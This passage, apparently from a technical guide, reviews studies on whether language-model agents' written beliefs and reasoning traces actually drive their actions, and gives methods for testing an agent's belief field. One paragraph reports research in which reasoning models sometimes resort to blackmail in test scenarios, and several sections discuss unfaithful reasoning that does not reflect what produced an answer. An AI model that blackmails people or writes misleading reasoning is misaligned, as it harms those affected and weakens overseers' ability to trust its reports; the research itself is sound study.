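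The model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better after it reasoned, even though those beliefs had become less precise. On grid states that the probes had not seen in training, they identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before the model reasoned and 13.1% afterwards.

These figures are based on rough estimates. The inferred values predicted 29.2% of moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues inferred the values separately for the two conditions, which makes the two gaps harder to compare.

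In the three clearest failures, the model moved into a wall. When the researchers asked it separately about the same grid, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Even in these cases, the question may have led the model to check something it had not considered when it moved.

### Changing the reasoning text

Okcu and colleagues then tested directly whether the model's written reasoning influenced its move. They took the prompt from one decision, added part of the reasoning from another in which the model had moved in a different direction, and forced an immediate choice. They did this with 396 mismatched pairs, cutting off the borrowed reasoning about 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through.

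At every cut, the model mostly followed the borrowed reasoning. The move that matched this reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that matched the prompt. Telling the model to ignore the borrowed reasoning changed its move in only 5.8% of cases.

This is strong evidence that the model relies on its reasoning text, but it does not isolate the effect of a belief. Much of that text describes the grid, including where the agent is and where the walls are, so borrowed reasoning also gives the agent a second description of its situation that contradicts the prompt.

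Okcu and colleagues also tested a smaller edit, which is more like changing a belief field. They stopped the model at 240 points in its reasoning and inserted one sentence saying that, on a second look at the grid, the correct move was the model's current second choice. The table covers the 201 cases in which that move differed from the one the model originally went on to make.

| Probability of the model's original move just before the insertion | Cases in which the model switched to the inserted move |
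|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form that named no move changed the model's choice in 9.6% of cases. This comparison, much like a filler control, shows that the content of the inserted sentence mattered, not just the interruption.

But the sentence named an action, not a belief. The equivalent for agent A would be a field containing "room 3 is the correct choice", which A would only have to repeat. If the field instead contained "B will take room 1", A would also have to work out that it should go elsewhere, and many models do this poorly even when they know what the other player will do. Editing a belief would therefore probably change fewer choices than these figures suggest.

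The inserted sentence also came immediately before the model's answer, so the model had no chance to check the claim against the grid. Most belief fields similarly come directly before the action.

### Editing activations instead of text

Editing the model's activations had much less effect in the grid world. Okcu and colleagues could predict fairly well how decided the model was from its activations at the last few tokens of the reasoning. But when they pushed those activations towards a particular move, the model switched to it in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random push of the same size. Replacing the activations of the last 12 tokens with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases.

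In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) report much higher success rates. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with two competing answers. For example, a prompt might state that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital. While the model reasoned, they repeatedly added an activation that encoded the answer it had not chosen.

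The success rates in the table measure different things.

| Experiment | What the edit pushed towards | What counted as success | Success | By chance or with a random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobotka and colleagues | A belief about the opponent | Action probabilities moved towards those for a real case | About 70% in the repeated game | 50% |
| Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues | One of two answers | Its score rose relative to the other answer | 66.7% to 85.4% | 50% |
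| Okcu and colleagues | A move | The model chose that move | 3.6% | 3.6% |

An intervention can shift the probabilities in the right direction almost every time but rarely change the final choice. The low figure for the grid world is therefore compatible with the two higher ones, although it covers only the edits that Okcu and colleagues tried.

The belief is also easier to link to the action in the experiment with competing answers, where the "belief" is the idea of New York and the "action" is to answer "New York". Strengthening one naturally strengthens the other. A belief about a teammate differs from the action it calls for, so the model has to infer "go to room 1" from "B will take room 2". Only the games in the first row required that kind of step, and success in them ranged from modest to none.

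Beliefs affect actions more strongly when the designer builds that link into the system. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026), a separate component predicts actions from numerical beliefs, and reversing the confident beliefs clearly changed its predictions.

### When does the model settle on an action?

An edit at the end of the reasoning can change a choice that the model may have made much earlier. To find out when the model chooses, Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points per decision and made the model move immediately at each one. They counted the choice as settled once the preferred move no longer changed at any later point.

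Across 1,276 decisions, the model's choice settled at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the model then typically wrote about 500 more tokens. The text gave little sign that the choice had settled. In the 753 decisions where the reasoning contained an explicit conclusion, the choice had almost always settled before it, by a median of 523 tokens.

A choice can be called settled only in hindsight. The preferred move changed six times on average before it stabilised, and even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance of a later change. Inserted sentences can also overturn a settled choice.

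The model rarely corrected its beliefs when it changed its preferred move. For 46 of the decisions, Okcu and colleagues repeatedly asked the model six questions during its reasoning: whether there was a wall on each of the four sides, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse in only 14 of those cases (2.1%).

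The 2.1% figure is good evidence that a model can change its action without changing its basic beliefs about the world, but poor evidence about beliefs concerning other agents. The prompt showed the whole grid and the state of the key, and neither changed while the model was reasoning. The model's changes of mind were probably about which route to take, which the questions didn't cover. An agent that is guessing at a teammate's plans has more reason to revise its beliefs as it reasons.

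Some models settle on an answer earlier than others. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on mathematics, logic and science questions. They looked for the sentence after which the model's confidence jumped the most. On average, Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. These averages exclude questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so easy questions alone don't explain the early settling.

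Whether written reasoning drives the answer also depends on the task. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from partial reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probes were accurate from the start. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes began near chance and improved as the model wrote more.

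Choosing one of three rooms is probably fairly easy, like deciding whether to call a tool, although predicting what a teammate will do from a long history could be hard.

### Is the reasoning text faithful?

A text is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models could give plausible explanations that left out what had caused their answers. Lanham and colleagues tested whether models relied on their written reasoning, for instance by cutting it short and asking for the answer.

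*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) applied this kind of test to an agent based on GPT-4o. A second model rewrote the first step of the agent's reasoning to contradict the original, and the agent continued from the rewritten step. It reached essentially the same answer in 77% of the audits. In one example, the agent started from the premise that humans do not cause climate change and still gave almost the same answer as before. Answers to mathematical questions changed much more often than answers to factual ones.

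These numbers are questionable because Khanzadeh describes a dataset of 500 questions but reports results for 30 audits, and the rates for the three subject areas (92%, 96% and 20%) cannot all come from 30 cases.

Khanzadeh's conclusion that the reasoning was mostly for show is also doubtful. The agent wrote its later steps afresh after each edit, and it often noticed the contradiction and returned to its original view. A model can't correct a false step without taking it into account. Khanzadeh's experiment measures whether an edit survives further reasoning, whereas Okcu and colleagues measured an edit's effect when the model had to answer immediately. It is therefore not surprising that edits seem to have a strong effect in the second study and none in the first.

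The agent could also recover most of the factual answers from memory, but not a prediction of what a new teammate will do next. If the prompt contains a log of the teammate's moves, though, the agent can redo its own prediction and notice that the edited one doesn't fit.

Scalena and colleagues avoid some of these problems by cutting the reasoning off instead of altering it. They point out that the effect of an alteration depends on how the model interprets it, and that the model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down. In one further test, which is particularly relevant to belief fields, they did change some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about hard mathematics problems, either before or after the answer had settled.

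| Share of numbers changed | Same answer after changes before the settling point | Same answer after changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Text before the settling point clearly mattered more. The model gave the same answer when Scalena and colleagues removed the text after that point, but altering half of the numbers in it changed the answer in 28% of cases. So a passage can add nothing to an answer in its original form and still change the answer when altered. The same may be true of a belief field.

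### When the field comes after a long trace

With a reasoning model, the field comes after the trace. If *r* is the trace, the influence of editing the field alone is:

*P*(*a* | *o*, *r*, *b′*) − *P*(*a* | *o*, *r*, *b*)

In the grid world, the move that Okcu and colleagues forced at the last point they tested matched the model's final move in all 1,276 decisions. If the schema had required a belief field between the trace and the move, the model would already have chosen its move before filling in the field. What it wrote there could then have had very little effect on the move, except perhaps in close cases.

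An edit to the same field might still change the action. Even when the model was at least 95% sure, a sentence that named another move changed the action in 62.5% of cases. So when an agent has just finished a long trace, an edit that changes its action is especially weak evidence that the original belief was the reason for the action.

The belief may affect the agent's choice before the agent fills in the field. Suppose that early in its trace, A writes "B usually goes to room 2, so I should take room 1", and later copies the first half of that sentence into the field. The belief drove the choice and the field reports it accurately, but the field itself had no effect. Alternatively, A may have picked room 1 because it was nearest and then filled in a belief that suited the choice. The output looks the same in both cases, and editing the field might also produce the same result in both.

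To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the belief where it first appears in the trace, delete everything after it and let the model continue. If A had picked room 1 only because it was nearest, the change should make little difference. The model may notice the false belief and correct it, which is also a weakness of Khanzadeh's test. This test differs from Khanzadeh's in that it measures the combined effect of the belief on the rest of the reasoning and on the action.

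An accurate belief field is useful to someone who reads the logs to find out what an agent expected, even if the field had no effect on the action. The lack of effect is a bigger problem for a harness that tries to improve the agent's play by correcting its beliefs. Suppose the harness changes the field to "B will take room 1" but leaves the reasoning trace in place. The model then has several hundred words that lead to room 1 and one sentence that counts against it. Okcu and colleagues found that a single late sentence can override such a trace if it names the action to take. It is still unclear whether a sentence about a teammate would do so as often.

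Shorter traces would not necessarily solve the problem. In the grid world, the choice settled about a third of the way through traces in the shortest quarter, compared with 60% in the longest quarter. The model seems to reason briefly when the choice is easy, and a field at the end has the least chance to change those decisions.

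## How can you test the belief field of your own agent?

You can first run whole episodes with the belief field, without it and with controls in its place, to find out whether the team does better and whether the beliefs are the reason. You can then return to saved decisions, edit the belief and let the agent choose again, which tests whether the belief's content affects the action. Finally, you can check how often the agent's actions are best responses to its own unedited predictions.

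Several of these tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced a model's reasoning with dots, reworded it and added mistakes to it. They meant each test to rule out one way the reasoning could be unfaithful, not to prove that it was faithful. The steps below work the same way.

This section uses the three-room search as its example, and all results for agents A and B are invented. An episode has ten rounds and succeeds if A and B pick the same room in at most three of them. B has no belief field and its prompt stays the same, so only A changes between versions.

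### Compare five versions

| Version of A | Successful episodes (of 300) | What the version is for |
|---|---|---|
| No field | 52% | Baseline |
| Belief field before the action | 61% | The design you want to test |
| Filler control before the action | 60% | Has the extra text without the belief |
| Belief field after the action | 54% | Has the request for a belief, but A writes it too late to use it |
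| True belief supplied | 97% | Shows what a perfect prediction would be worth |

The belief field beats no field by 9 points, which suggests that adding it has some effect. But the filler control, which doesn't mention B, does almost as well. Without this control, you would probably have credited the beliefs with the whole gain.

A gain with the field after the action would point to the request, not to anything A wrote. (With a reasoning model, the request can also lead A to predict B in its trace.)

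For the last version, the harness asks B for its choice first, keeps it out of the log and writes it into A's field. If A still does badly, better predictions won't fix the problem, because A can't use them or the task doesn't reward them. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) used a similar test on agents that had overlooked something they observed in a simulated environment. Correcting their beliefs by hand raised their success rate markedly, so the agents could act well once they had the right belief. But the test covered only cases with such an oversight, and the gain over all cases would be smaller.

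You may also want to know how well A predicts B when A has no belief field. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) suggests having every agent write a one-sentence forecast of the others before each action, then comparing the forecast with what they do. It also suggests testing each agent alone, to check that the weakness lies in its assumptions about the others. The forecasts are a good way to measure accuracy, but a forecast in A's own output is itself a belief field and may change how A plays. You can avoid this by asking for the forecast in a separate call and keeping the answer out of A's later prompts.

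### Choose the filler carefully

A filler field should have the same position and about the same length as the belief field, but contain nothing about teammates. For example, agent A could describe the rooms' doors and floors.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with filler (rows of dots) and found no gain in accuracy on any of eight tasks. Newer models can behave differently. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer arithmetic problems without written reasoning. Some prompts also contained the numbers from 1 to 100, and others contained the problem ten times.

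| Model | Problem only | With counting | With the problem repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |

Text with no useful content can raise a model's score by 12 points, and a belief field might do the same regardless of its content. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gives a reason. In DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, the researchers could read intermediate results from the activations at the filler positions, and moving those activations from one example to another changed the answers to match. The filler helped whether the model wrote it or was given it.

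This makes filler a better control, since both versions of A get the extra computation and differ only in what the text is about. But the results for Gemini 3 Pro suggest that, with counting as the filler, a belief field could look excellent simply because the counting did harm. It would be safer to test two kinds of filler, one with irrelevant text and one that restates the observation, and check whether the belief field beats the better of them.

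### How many episodes are enough?

For two versions with success rates *p₁* and *p₂* over *n* episodes each, the 95% interval for the difference is:

(*p₁* − *p₂*) ± 1.96 × √[ *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n* ]

With 300 episodes per version, the square root is about 0.04. The gain over no field is 9 points, with an interval from about 1 to 17. The gain over filler is 1 point, plus or minus 8. That range includes beliefs helping by 9 points or hurting by 7, so the result can't show that their content is useless.

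Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for choosing the number of episodes in advance. For separate episodes and a difference δ that you want to be able to detect, it becomes:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*) ] / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. To detect a rise from 60% to 65%, you need 7.84 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,500 episodes per version. With 300 episodes per version, you would miss that gain about three times out of four.

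You can reduce the number of episodes by having every version play the same 300 starting situations and comparing the results situation by situation. This removes the noise that comes from some situations being hard for all versions. With a correlation of 0.3 between the versions' results, you would need about 1,000 episodes instead of 1,500. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does these calculations and can simulate cases in which two versions find the same items hard.

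It helps to decide which comparison matters before you run anything, because five versions make ten pairs, and the more pairs you compare, the more likely one is to differ by chance. The 9-point gain has a p-value of about 0.026, which would be significant as a single planned test but not after the correction that *evalci* applies to a full set of pairs. For most purposes, the comparison to plan is the belief field against filler.

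To conclude that the content doesn't help, you also need to decide in advance what gain is too small to matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such bounds in advance for its own measurements. If a gain below 5 points isn't worth the extra tokens, an interval entirely below 5 would justify dropping the field, but here the interval reaches 9. Narrowing it to plus or minus 3 points would take about 2,000 episodes per version.

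### Edit the belief at saved decisions

For the edit tests, you save everything A had received and written just before it chose a room. You then change only the belief and let A choose again. Suppose you do this at 200 decisions, each from a different episode.

| What the field contains on the second run | A picks a different room | What the edit helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The same belief | 6% | The changes are random variation |
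| A paraphrase | 8% | A reacts to any new wording |
| The reverse of the belief | 70% | A ignores what the field says |
| A belief from another episode, with the reversed prediction | 66% | A reacts only to your handwritten sentence |
| A belief from another episode, with the same prediction | 9% | Borrowed text disrupts A whatever it predicts |

The first row is easy to forget, but you need it to tell whether 8% for the paraphrase is high, because a model that samples its output will sometimes choose differently from the same text. If the model's interface gives you the probability of each room, you can compare those instead to detect smaller shifts with less noise.

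When there are more than two options, a belief can be reversed in more than one way. If A wrote "B will take room 2" and went to room 1, the useful reversal is "B will take room 1", because it makes A's original choice a bad one. "B will not take room 2" gives A less reason to move, because B might still go to room 3.

A paraphrase meant to be harmless can change more than the wording. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had a language model reword the reasoning of nine open reasoning models, which then continued from the new text. The rewording removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check", and accuracy fell. If A wrote "B will probably take room 2", then "B is going to room 2" states a stronger belief, so both the paraphrase and the reversal should keep the "probably".

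The borrowed beliefs complement the reversals because they have A's own style and kinds of reasons, which a handwritten sentence lacks. But those reasons may be false in the new episode. For example, "B has taken room 1 three times" can't be true in round 2. Borrowing from the same round of a similar game makes this less likely.

In this example, the text in the field clearly drives the action. With 200 independent decisions, the figure is 70% plus or minus 6 points for reversals and 8% plus or minus 4 points for paraphrases. This doesn't show that A's own belief caused its original choice, though. You can check that by adding a row with the field left blank.

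### Pick decisions where an edit could matter

At many decisions, the best action is the same whatever the agent believes about its teammate, so you can't learn anything by editing the belief. If room 2 is locked and B is already in room 3, A should go to room 1 whatever it believes about B's plans. Most cases in Yin and colleagues' calendar task had this problem. Before running the edits, you can have a program compute the best responses to the original belief and to its replacement, then keep only the decisions where the original action stops being a best response. You can also report how many decisions you discarded. If you discarded nearly all of them, the task has few decisions where changing the belief should change the action.

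*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes an edit that was weak for a similar reason. Its model predicted where agents were going, partly from their beliefs about which of 24 places were open. The edit marked an agent's goal as closed and similar places as open. But most agents already believed that the similar places were open, so only the change to the goal had much effect. The effect was also larger when the model was given a quarter of the agent's path than when it was given half, because a longer path is better evidence of the goal. For A, it would be sensible to include early rounds and report them separately.

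An edit can also fail because it contradicts what the agent has seen, such as the log of B's past choices. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how much implausible edits matter, using scenarios in which reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail. They inserted sentences into the reasoning, such as ones expressing doubt or pointing out other options. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences that the model itself had produced at the same point, and that the researchers selected for their meaning, had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail.

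Those models kept reasoning after the insertion and could override it. An agent that acts immediately after the field has less chance to, which may be why handwritten sentences worked so well in Okcu and colleagues' grid world. The method is still easy to copy. You can have A fill in the field 50 times at the same decision and, if any of the answers name room 1, use one of them as the replacement. If none do, changing the field to room 1 mainly tests whether A acts on the field or the log.

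This selects decisions where A is unsure, and beliefs may matter less there. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, flipping numerical beliefs near 0.5 barely changed the predicted actions, unlike flipping confident ones. If your agent states probabilities, you can group the results by confidence.

Beliefs that name the agent's own action cause the opposite problem and make the field look more influential than it is. Agents often write things like "B will take room 2, so I should take room 1". If you replace the whole sentence with "B will take room 1, so I should take room 2", A can copy the second half. The easiest fix is to restrict the prediction to the values 1, 2 and 3, delete any mention of A's own plans from the rest of the field, and then edit only the prediction. This doesn't work for second-order beliefs such as "B expects me to take room 1", because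 they have to mention A's action. For those, you can check that A sometimes chooses a different room from the one named.

### Count episodes, not decisions

Testing every round of a few episodes is tempting because it gives you hundreds of decisions cheaply. But if A decides in round 1 that B likes room 2, it will probably write much the same belief in the next nine rounds and respond to edits in much the same way. If you take *m* decisions from each episode and their results have a correlation of ρ, then *N* decisions are worth only about:

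*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If decisions within an episode have a correlation of 0.3, 200 decisions from 20 episodes are equivalent to about 54 independent decisions. The margin of error on the 70% figure then doubles from 6 to 12 percentage points. In one reading test with several questions on each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

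You can compute the interval by repeatedly drawing whole episodes at random, rather than single decisions, and recalculating the result each time. You can do the same with anything else the decisions share, such as a map or a partner. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* rechecked its edits using one average per agent, which left only 15 averages per test set. The effect still held for agents that were not in the training data, and the paper bases its conclusion on those agents.

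### If you can't see the reasoning

With a reasoning model, you would ideally edit the belief field while holding the reasoning trace fixed, or edit the belief where it first appears in the trace. You can do both with open-weight models, but mostly not with the leading commercial ones.

Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* says that users never receive the raw trace of a Claude model, only a summary or nothing, and that they can't switch the trace off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. OpenAI also hides the trace, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reject requests to run without reasoning. Replaying saved decisions has also become harder because, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, some Anthropic models now return an error if a user changes the messages before a trace. The user can have the trace removed instead, but then the tested agent lacks reasoning that the original had.

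You can ask for the belief in one call, edit it, and put it into the prompt of a second call that asks only for the action. This tests the combined effect of the edited belief on the new trace and on the choice. The test is fair if your agent already works this way, but if it normally does everything in one call, you are testing a different design.

You could also run the edits on a model that lets you turn reasoning off, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 at its lower effort settings. The result would apply to that model without reasoning and might not carry over to the agent you use. The comparison of five versions doesn't have this limitation, because it needs only the agents' scores.

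### Compare the actions with the predictions

The edit tests show that A reacts to the field, but not that it reacts sensibly. To check whether it does, you can count how often A's action in the original, unedited decisions was a best response to its own prediction. In the three-room search, this is how often A avoided the room it expected B to take.

Suppose it did so 88% of the time. An agent that picks rooms at random would avoid the predicted room 67% of the time, but that may be the wrong comparison, because agents have habits. If A goes to room 1 in 80% of rounds and predicts room 2 in 80% of rounds, it will usually avoid the predicted room even if the two have nothing to do with each other. Let *p_k* be the share of A's actions that are room *k*, and *q_k* the share of its predictions. If the two are unrelated, the rate to expect is:

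1 − Σ *p_k* *q_k*

With 10% for each of the remaining rooms, the expected rate is 83%, so A's actual rate of 88% would be unimpressive. If A's habits were weaker and the expected rate were 68%, an actual rate of 88% would be well above it.

For more complicated tasks, you can get the expected rate by shuffling. You pair each action with a prediction from a different episode, check whether the action would have been a best response to that prediction, and average over many shuffles. You shuffle within the same round or type of situation so that you don't mistake a shared reaction to the situation for a connection between belief and action.

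This check rules out an agent that responds to its beliefs in the wrong direction, but agreement alone doesn't show influence.

### Put the results together

A's written belief drives its action, and the action usually makes sense given the belief. But the team does about as well when A writes filler instead. Poor predictions by A could easily explain both results.

Suppose A predicts B's room correctly 35% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. When the prediction is right, A avoids B. When it is wrong, B is in one of the other two rooms, and A walks into the same one half the time. If *a* is the accuracy, and A always follows its prediction, the chance of avoiding B in a round is:

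*a* + (1 − *a*)/2 = (1 + *a*)/2

| Accuracy of A's predictions | Rounds in which A avoids B | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (guessing) | 66.7% | 56% |
| 35% | 67.5% | 58% |
| 50% | 75% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 35%, A can follow every belief it writes and still gain only 2 points over an agent that picks rooms at random. You would need more than 9,000 episodes per version to detect that gain. So you can conclude that the text drives the action, but not that its content helps. The 9-point gain over the version without a field may have another cause. For example, A may have a habit of going where B tends to go, and writing almost anything first might disrupt it.

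The table shows what to do in each of the four possible cases. "Helps" means that the belief field beats the filler control.

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Drives the action and helps | The predictions are good enough, and the agent uses them | Keep the field, and test it again with new teammates or a new model |
| Drives the action, no sign that it helps | The predictions are barely better than guessing, or the task doesn't reward good ones | Measure accuracy and look at the version with true beliefs |
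| Helps, but doesn't drive the action | The request makes the agent consider its teammate, or it has already used the belief in its trace | Move the field after the action, or replace it with one line in the prompt |
| Neither | The agent ignores the field or can't work out a response, or every belief recommends the same action | Ask the agent for the best response to a given belief, and check the task before dropping the field |

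The second row is not unusual for written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues compared eight tasks and found little relation between how much reasoning improved accuracy and how much the answers depended on it. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 point, but cutting it short changed the answers more than it did on six of the other seven tasks.

A succeeded in 97% of episodes in the version with true beliefs, so it can use a good prediction when it has one. You can test whether B is predictable with a short program that goes through the logs and always predicts the room B has chosen most often so far. If the program is right half the time, A is missing a pattern that the harness could count for it, and the field may be worth keeping. If the program also gets about 35%, you can try one or two other simple rules, such as predicting B's last room. If they do no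 better, B is probably close to unpredictable, and you can remove the field.

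## What makes a stated belief govern the action?

A prompt can ask an agent to act on its stated belief, but the model may still give that belief little weight. For instance, even when Llama was reminded that Mary didn't know about the mould, it predicted her behaviour not much better than guessing. To make actions depend more on the belief, a designer can hide other information from the agent, have a program compute or restrict its actions, or train the model on its partner's thoughts.

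### Leaving the agent nothing else to go on

Agent A's prompt contains the log of B's past rooms as well as A's belief about B, so A can ignore the belief and go by the log. One remedy is to leave the log out. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, split each turn into two model calls:

- belief ~ *π*( · | instructions, previous belief, last action, its result)
- action ~ *π*( · | instructions, belief)

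Anything the agent learns during the task can affect its actions only through the written belief, which people can read. These beliefs are about the task (for example, which letters a secret word contains), not about teammates.

Agents often performed worse when the history was hidden and they had only their written beliefs to act on. Lidayan and colleagues tested this on five tasks, including Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind and diagnosing a customer's faulty device. Compared with agents that saw the full history, success fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where the gap was large, agents that wrote beliefs but kept the history generally did better than those without it, so writing beliefs was not the main problem. Many failures began when an agent left something out of its belief or recorded an event that had not happened, and the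 error stayed in the belief on later turns.

These failures suggest that the text guided the actions. In Wordle, an agent that ignored its belief would have no feedback and could hardly win. But this evidence comes from the design and from reading the beliefs, not from an edit test.

Training reduced the performance lost when an agent acts on its stated belief instead of the full history. In a game of guessing a three-character code, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 9.7 wrong guesses after training with the full history and 10.8 after training with only its belief. When the training also rewarded accurate beliefs, the belief-only agent averaged 9.0. A program could grade those beliefs by working out which characters were still possible. A belief about a teammate is harder to grade because the grader would need to know what the teammate thinks.

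### Computing the action from the belief

A model may choose a bad action from a correct belief, even when that belief is the only information it has, but code can choose the action instead. If A states how likely B is to take each room, one line of code can send A to the room that B is least likely to take. The belief then governs the action by construction, as it largely did in PCM-LLM, the treasure-hunting system that calculated its moves. However, the designer must know how to score the actions, and nothing corrects a wrong belief before it determines the action.

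Two systems from 2026 learn this step from data. Both predict how other agents will behave, but neither is a prompted teammate that writes down a belief and acts on it, so they are evidence about the architecture and not about belief fields.

*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, from March, predicts how residents react to a wildfire, using surveys of people who lived through two fires in the United States. It gives each resident six beliefs, such as "my home would be damaged" and "I might become injured", and assigns each a probability. A language model turns what the resident has seen and heard into numbers. The rest of the system uses these numbers to update the beliefs, allowing for the resident's earlier beliefs and for links between them. It then predicts the action:

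*P*(action, beliefs | earlier beliefs, observation) = *P*(action | beliefs) × *P*(beliefs | earlier beliefs, observation)

The first factor on the right does not include the observation, so an evacuation order can change the predicted action only by changing the beliefs.

To measure how much the beliefs mattered, the researchers reversed some of them while keeping the observation fixed. They set low probabilities to 1 and high ones to 0, then had the system predict again.

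| Beliefs reversed | Predicted reactions that changed | Predicted evacuation decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (below 0.2 or above 0.8) | 65% | 16% |
| Uncertain (0.4 to 0.6) | 16% | 3% |

The reactions include looking for more information and starting to prepare. However, raising a belief from 0.1 to 1 changes it by 0.9, while raising one from 0.45 to 1 changes it by only 0.55. The size of the edit, rather than confidence, may therefore explain some of the difference between the rows.

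The evacuation figures also show that even when information can affect an action only through a stated belief, changing the belief can rarely change the action. Most predictions about who would evacuate stayed the same when the confident beliefs were reversed. Perhaps the system had learned that most residents in the data made the same decision, whatever they believed.

With Qwen3-8B supplying the numbers, the system predicted 84% of reactions and 92% of evacuation decisions correctly. When asked directly, the same model got 28% and 69% right, but it had no training on the survey data. The system's main drawback is that the designer has to choose the beliefs in advance. The number of combinations also doubles with each added belief, from 64 for six beliefs to 32,768 for fifteen, although the calculation for fifteen took less than four milliseconds.

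*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, from November, predicts which of 24 places a simulated pedestrian is walking to. From the pedestrian's past walks, a network estimates which places they prefer and which they believe are open. It predicts the destination from these two estimates and the current path:

destination = *f*(preferences, beliefs, current path)

A researcher can edit either estimate and run the last step again. Halfway along the path, replacing the preferences with those of someone seeking food, for example, raised the probability of food places by roughly 14 to 34 points, depending on how the researchers constructed the new preferences. Marking the pedestrian's destination as closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones.

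The belief had its own input to the prediction, but training gave it very little weight. A version without the belief component predicted destinations about as well, to within one point. The simulated pedestrians also held false beliefs about at most five of the 24 places, so the network had few false beliefs to learn from.

The researchers also made the same edits in the simulator to see where a pedestrian with the changed belief or preference would go. The table shows how often the network's output matched the simulator's. The ranges cover familiar and new pedestrians, with few or many false beliefs.

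| What changed | Same destination | Simulator's destination among the network's top five |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 6% to 9% | 35% to 37% |
| Preference | 9% to 22% | 33% to 47% |
| Random choice among 24 places | 4% | 21% |

Agreement was better than chance but low. An exact match is difficult because several destinations are plausible halfway along a path. Still, the results show that a belief can affect a prediction even when the prediction is wrong about what someone with that belief would do.

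Forcing the prediction through the two estimates did not reduce accuracy overall. On belief patterns absent from training, the network identified 51.9% of destinations from complete paths, compared with 43.6% for a similar network that could bypass the estimates. But training required the true beliefs and preferences of every pedestrian, which are available only in a simulation.

### Letting a program narrow the choice

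*Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* applies a similar idea to language models that play Hanabi with a belief graph, which maps what each player knows. It tests six situations, and the graph's content made a clear difference in only one. In that situation, a teammate's hint makes a card look ready to play, but the player should wait because the hint is about a later turn. To recognise this, the player needs a second-order belief, which is a belief about what the teammate thinks the player knows.

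Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly only about 20% of the time when the prompt included the correct graph as text, and did about as well when the graph was outdated, false or missing. A program then used the graph to simulate how each action would change what the players knew, ranked the actions, and made Gemini choose from a shortlist of three. Gemini now chose correctly every time. It never chose correctly from a random shortlist, so limiting its options was not enough to produce the improvement.

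In the first version, Gemini had to work out what the graph implied, whereas in the second it received the result. This comparison is strong evidence that the program's ranking governed the action, but weaker evidence that Gemini used a belief. The graph's summary contained the instruction "Do not play card 3", which nearly states the answer. An example shortlist from another version of the experiment also included the wrong action, with a low score. If Gemini's shortlist was similar, the program did not rule out the mistake and only showed the model which option was best.

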